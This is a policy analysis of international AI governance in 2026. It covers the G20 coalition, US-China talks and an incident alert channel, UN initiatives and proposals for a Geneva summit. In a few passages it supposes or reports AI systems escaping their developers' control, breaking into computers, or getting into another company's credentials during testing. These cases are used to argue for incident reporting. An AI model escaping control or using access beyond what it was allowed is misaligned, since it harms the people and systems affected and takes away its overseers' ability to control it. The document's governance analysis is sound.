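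But the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, works by consensus, so unwilling governments could veto the coalition's proposals. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejects global AI rules, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both Washington and Beijing on board. Britain presents itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That may explain why Burnham did not sign the September text, but it would be awkward to combine that role with leading a coalition. In 2015 the presidency and the coalition were separate, even if they helped each other.

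Britain plans to seek agreement on technical standards first, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. This seems wise, since a government can accept a common way of testing models without accepting any limit on them. The plan follows the example of Gordon Brown's G20 presidency in 2009, when he brought rich countries together to tighten financial regulation. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the banking crisis had already hurt every government involved, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts.

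Britain intends to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although MPs are pressing for stronger oversight at home. This order looks mistaken, because if Britain waits for the G20, one reluctant member can delay British law as well as the international standards. A government that already has a law can also show others that the law works, and can offer to recognise tests that companies have passed elsewhere.

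### What leverage do these countries have?

States without leading developers still control things that developers need.

| Lever | Who holds it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada | A ban also deprives a country's own businesses of the model |
| Chip supply | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | A cut-off would hurt suppliers and allies, and invite American retaliation |
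| Energy and sites | Norway, Canada, Gulf states | Developers can build elsewhere |
| Talent | Canada, Britain, France | Researchers can move |
| Public opinion | Any country whose leaders can get attention abroad | Slow, and weak where the press is not free |

The Netherlands has the most powerful single lever, its control over export licences for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The Dutch government would be very reluctant to withhold licences over a testing dispute, because the machines contain American technology and the factories that buy them supply everyone, including the coalition.

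Market access is easier to use, but only if the coalition's market is large enough. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year in profit, and proper outside testing would cost it 10 in fees and delays. If the countries that require testing account for 6 of that profit, the developer does better to leave them, but if they account for 25, it does better to pay for the tests. The threat of losing access works when the developer's profit in those countries exceeds the cost of complying. For an expensive test, the first six signatories of the Paris Call might not be a large enough market, but the whole European Union probably would be.

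The developer also has to believe the threat. If businesses in the coalition gain 40 a year from using the model, they lose more from a ban than the company does, and the company may expect governments to back down. The American decision on Fable made this problem worse, because it showed that Washington can take a model away whether or not the coalition wants to keep it. Smaller threats are easier to believe. For example, a coalition could require testing only for models that run hospitals, banks or power grids, where a few weeks' delay would be tolerable.

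Using public opinion takes few resources, and it already seems to be having an effect. When Burnham was about to take office, Manthorpe wrote that AI was not a priority for him. Within about four months, Burnham had promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, though Enikos reports that he at first needed persuading even to give it its own cabinet minister. Voters' fears probably contributed to the change. But attention that rises this quickly can also fall quickly, and the 2015 coalition took four years to build.

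### A step towards a wider agreement, or a substitute?

Economists use the word "club" for a group whose members get benefits that outsiders do not. In 2015, William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would cut emissions and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else, so that staying out would cost more than joining. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer similarly restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The Paris Call offers its members no such benefit, so a government that stays out loses only some good publicity.

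Incident alerts could become a benefit of membership. If the signatories told one another within hours that a model had escaped its controls or found a way into widely used software, other governments would want those warnings too. The signatories could not keep the warnings entirely to themselves, because an attack that spread through an outsider's networks would soon reach theirs. But they could send everyone a basic warning and reserve the technical details for governments that report their own incidents in return.

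The danger is that a club becomes a substitute for a wider agreement. Governments produced the September text, the Paris Call and the Manchester Compact within ten weeks, and the three overlap heavily. A leader can sign the least demanding one and tell voters that the problem is being dealt with, and companies can do the same. Governments outside the club may also come to see safety as other countries' project, much as China and India saw the High Ambition Coalition.

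The climate talks give some support to both views. In 2015 the coalition strengthened an agreement that nearly every government adopted, because there was a negotiation it could influence. In Antalya in 2026, some of its members helped stop a weak text but could not get a stronger one. A small AI group therefore seems most useful when it brings finished work to a larger meeting. The Geneva summit in June 2027 would be a natural place to do this.

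The signatories could have a result ready for Geneva without negotiating any new text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral could each give one recent model to the network of institutes, which would run the same tests on all three and publish the findings in the common format that the Paris Call promises. The exercise would be small, but governments that had not signed could inspect the results in Geneva, and a company that declined to take part would have to explain why testing was not "appropriate" in its case.

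## What can AI summits achieve while the United States and China disagree?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris Call, so it leaves out the two countries that matter most for advanced AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution review, cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. It also summarises a closed meeting of experts in July 2026.

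### Who should write the rules?

At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He conceded that AI, which he calls "super intelligence", had harmful elements that needed careful management.

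The US government seems to object mainly to anyone else controlling AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers decide whether to give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model before release, and rules out compulsory licences. Yet the government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 that month.

The main American initiative abroad, Pax Silica, is meant to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan joined that month and all signed the September call for compulsory testing, so membership does not stop a government from asking for stricter rules than Washington wants.

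China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly takes nearly the opposite position. In Shenzhen he called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. In July he had argued for shared rules and technical standards. His government has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Some experts at the Brookings meeting called it more of an "optics exercise", with no Western signatories, few African ones and no clear commitments.

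China supports a role for the UN too. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it backed talks within the UN on an international AI institution, and in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy used a UN conference in Geneva to launch a scheme for pooling tests of AI models. Supporting the UN makes the United States look isolated, and China risks little by doing so, because developing countries have a majority there and many of them care more about access to AI than about limits on it.

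However, Xi has not offered to slow AI development. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, says that both leaders rebuffed calls from inside the American technology industry to do so. They disagree mainly over who should write the rules, and China's support for global governance does not imply support for strict limits.

### Four meetings and an alert channel

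American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. They seem to have held none in 2025, since the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for September 2026 as the first under the Trump administration.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start talks between their governments |
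| 20 September | New York | The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposes a system of incident alerts |
| 24–26 September | Washington | Both governments announce a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | Trump reports agreement on "minimum guardrails"; Bessent reports one on human involvement in military decisions |
| Mid-December | Miami, at the G20 | Trump and Xi expect to meet again |

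The AI incident alert channel between the United States and China is the most concrete result. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials four days before Xi's visit to the White House and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Both governments confirmed the channel within a week. This suggests that they can agree quickly on a narrow subject once they set aside the dispute over chips.

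The United States and China have not yet explained how their channel for AI incidents will work. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. These gaps matter more than the difference in names, which is harmless. The American announcement described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one used "AI" in both places, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

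The results from Shenzhen are harder to assess. Trump told NBC that he and Xi wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

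That would go further than Biden and Xi's understanding of November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The only source for the military promise is therefore one American official, though the promise fits Xi's public remarks about human control. It also applies only to "major" operations, and nobody has said which operations count as major.

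These arrangements depend heavily on the two presidents. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. An alert channel is most valuable when relations are bad, so it needs permanent staff who will answer even during a trade dispute.

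### Could they repeat their climate announcement?

The obvious precedent is Obama and Xi's joint climate announcement of November 2014. Neither country had to trust the other very much, because each set a domestic target it could meet with its own laws and power stations, and China wanted cleaner air anyway.

Limits on AI would require far more trust because both governments see the technology as a source of military and economic power. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. Some Chinese commentators say Washington asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that believes its rival is afraid of losing its lead will suspect that any proposed limit is meant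 to hold it back.

Suppose a government gains 10 by secretly breaking an agreement, but loses that gain and suffers a penalty of 20 if the other side finds out. Cheating is worthwhile on average if the chance of being caught is below one in three. If the gain is 40, because it includes a military lead, cheating is worthwhile if that chance is below two in three. An AI agreement therefore needs better monitoring than a climate agreement, but AI is harder to monitor. Outsiders can see a large data centre from the air, but they can't see whether its computers are training a forbidden model or running a shop's website.

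Late detection also matters more for AI than for emissions. A country that hides some extra emissions for a year gets slightly cheaper energy. The UN panel reports that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, a country that hid a year of banned development would end the year with agents three to eight times as capable by this measure. By the time its rival found out, the lead might be too large for any penalty to undo.

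Parts of the 2014 method could still work if each government announced something it already wanted to do at home. Both governments want to know what their own companies' models can do before criminals find out. American government testers have agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Chinese AI law already covers misuse, malfunction and wider systemic risks. The two presidents could announce side by side that each government will test its own country's leading models before release.

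Bessent has said he expects the two sides to share good practice on such tests, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The American promise would be weak, because the June order relies on volunteers and does not specify what the government will test for during its 30 days. But even weak domestic promises from both countries would give other governments more to work with than they have now.

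### Does it help that so few countries matter?

There is a good argument that an AI deal should be easier than a climate deal. Two governments have authority over 90 per cent of the largest AI machines, while no two countries produce close to that share of the world's emissions. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they depend on a few makers of chips and chip-making equipment. Two governments can also negotiate without a voting rule, a large conference hall or a dispute over who may attend.

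Tracking advanced chips might even solve part of the monitoring problem, because inspectors can count them and a very large training run needs a great many. If both governments knew where those chips were, either would find it much harder to hide a big project.

The United States already uses restrictions on chip sales to compete with China. Bessent says the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the best that China can buy under licence, and he describes the restrictions as part of keeping the American lead. China is unlikely to let American inspectors count its chips while the United States is trying to limit how many it has. The two countries could conceivably trade access to chips for inspections, but each would have to give up something it now treats as essential to its security.

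The opportunity for such a deal may also pass. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own chips. He says they are many years behind, though he has good reason to claim that in public. If they catch up, there will be more suppliers to monitor, and the United States will have less to offer.

The uneven split of computing power between the two countries also makes bargaining harder. The United States has 75 per cent of it and would see an equal limit as giving up its lead. China would see a limit that kept the present proportions as a promise to stay behind. Both countries had large emissions in 2014, but neither saw emissions as something to compete for.

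Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their models for free. A government can supervise a few companies, but it cannot recall a model from millions of computers. According to the experts at the Brookings meeting, some Chinese companies have begun to release models in stages and hold more back, mostly for commercial reasons. That helps a little with future models.

On balance, having few countries and companies involved makes an agreement easier to negotiate but no easier to trust. The United States and China would therefore do better to start with subjects on which neither gains much from cheating than with a limit on the power of AI models.

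### The UN's slower route

The UN has the opposite problem, since nearly every country is a member. On 6 and 7 July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which Tanner and colleagues describe as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, companies, academics and campaigners. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. The second session will be in New York in May 2027.

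In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If the UN's members wrote a framework today, it would therefore probably focus more on data centres and training for poorer countries than on the dangers of the most advanced models. Capacity building is a legitimate aim, and countries without an AI industry have few other places to pursue it.

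The UN also has a new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members from all five UN regions. Its chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's first report, which it presented in Geneva, argues that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The chairs made no policy recommendations and left governments to draw their own conclusions, so as not to politicise the evidence. This should help the panel keep the attention of both the United States and China.

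On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Before the Copenhagen summit, governments had two years, a treaty and a secretariat, but they still arrived without a usable draft. To meet Guterres's deadline, they would have to agree on a framework in half that time, without a treaty or secretariat to support them.

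The schedule makes the goal look even less realistic. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it for nearly the whole year. The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, six months before the deadline. The scientific panel has a three-year mandate, but it does not negotiate.

A repeat of Copenhagen's public collapse is unlikely. The UN General Assembly can adopt a non-binding resolution by vote, so a few objectors could not block it. Diplomats can also write a "framework" within a year if it is only a short list of principles. The more likely danger is that most countries vote for a document that the United States ignores, and leaders then describe the subject as settled. Independent oversight would be harder to achieve, because inspectors would need access to American and Chinese laboratories.

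A deadline can still be useful if it is for a smaller task. Guterres's successor could ask for an agreed definition of a serious AI incident by November 2027 and leave oversight for later. Governments in Copenhagen might have done better with similarly modest expectations.

### Subjects to settle first

The experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. They suggested cooperation on how to respond when something goes wrong with a model that anyone can download, and on how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. The table adds three subjects that the two governments have already discussed.

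| Subject | Position in November 2026 | What an AI summit could add |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Both governments have agreed on a channel | A shared definition, and a way to warn other countries |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent reports an agreement in principle | Support from other countries with advanced armed forces |
| Testing before release | The United States expects an exchange of good practice | Joint tests that other countries can inspect |
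| Incidents with downloadable models | Experts' suggestion | Promises from the companies that host and distribute the models |
| Risks to the financial system | Experts' suggestion | A common reporting form for banks and AI suppliers |

Incident alerts are the best place to start because a government can benefit from them without trusting its rival's intentions. If an American model escaped its developer's control and began breaking into computers, China would want to know quickly, and the United States would not want China to mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Bessent gives the second reason when he says the dialogue should prevent a misunderstanding "between our two systems".

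For an alert to work, the developer has to notice the problem and tell its own government. Officials there then have to decide whether it is serious enough to report, and tell their counterparts what they know. The other government has to warn the companies and agencies that might be affected. A delay at any step could make the alert useless, and the developer may prefer to keep the problem quiet.

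A serious incident is also hard to define. One expert at the Brookings meeting mentioned a recent breach in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models got into internal data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The victim was not a Chinese company, but many Chinese developers publish their models there. It is unclear whether the United States would have to report such a case. If the threshold for reporting is too low, officials will receive so many alerts that they stop reading them, and if it is too high, the channel will go unused until a disaster.

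Governments may also hold back an alert out of embarrassment or fear. A rival that receives a warning learns that a laboratory has lost control of something, and may also learn how the laboratory's systems work. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a very short first message that gives only the kind of system affected, the time and any protective steps, and leaves the cause for later.

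### What the Geneva summit could add

A channel between the United States and China would not warn Brazil or Kenya, whose hospitals and banks might run the same faulty model. At the Geneva summit in June 2027, Switzerland could invite governments and companies to agree on a basic warning that anyone could receive. The Paris Call signatories have already promised to explore such a system. The system should use the same short message as the American and Chinese channel, so that officials do not have to translate between two forms during an emergency.

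Definitions would be a good subject for Geneva as well. New York and California have coordinated their definitions of AI incidents, and the OECD has its own classification. China does not belong to the OECD and might be reluctant to adopt its classification, but it could accept a similar one from a meeting it had attended. The text could stay technical and leave out global regulation, which would give the American delegation less reason to refuse it.

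Switzerland could go further and hold a rehearsal. Officials and company staff would receive a fictional report of an escaped AI model and have a few hours to decide whom to tell and what to say. Nobody would have to sign anything. The exercise would reveal missing telephone numbers and unclear responsibilities with much less harm than a real emergency. It would work best if American and Chinese officials took part together, though twenty other governments could learn a good deal without them.

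Joint testing would be more ambitious. China was not a founding member of the existing network of testing institutes, and it now has its own scheme for pooling tests. Experts at the Brookings meeting thought the two countries might also split over standards for AI agents. Before any such split, both could run the same agreed tests on models that are already public and present the differences in their results in Geneva. Neither would have to reveal a secret model, and each would learn whether it was interpreting the other's test results correctly.

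These tasks suggest a rough division of labour.

| Channel | Good for | Bad for |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese talks | Alerts, military promises and anything that needs secrecy | Protecting other countries |
| AI summits | Promises by companies, shared tests and rehearsals | Binding rules |
| The UN | Scientific evidence, help for poorer countries and broad support | Fast decisions, and rules that need American consent |

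The dates fit together fairly well. Trump and Xi could name the people who will run their channel when they meet in Miami in December. In May, the UN's members could meet in New York to discuss how to define an incident, with the panel's next report available to them. Governments could then rehearse using the definition at the Geneva summit a month later. If the Miami meeting produces nothing, Switzerland should prepare the definition and the rehearsal with whichever governments are willing, and keep places open for the United States and China.
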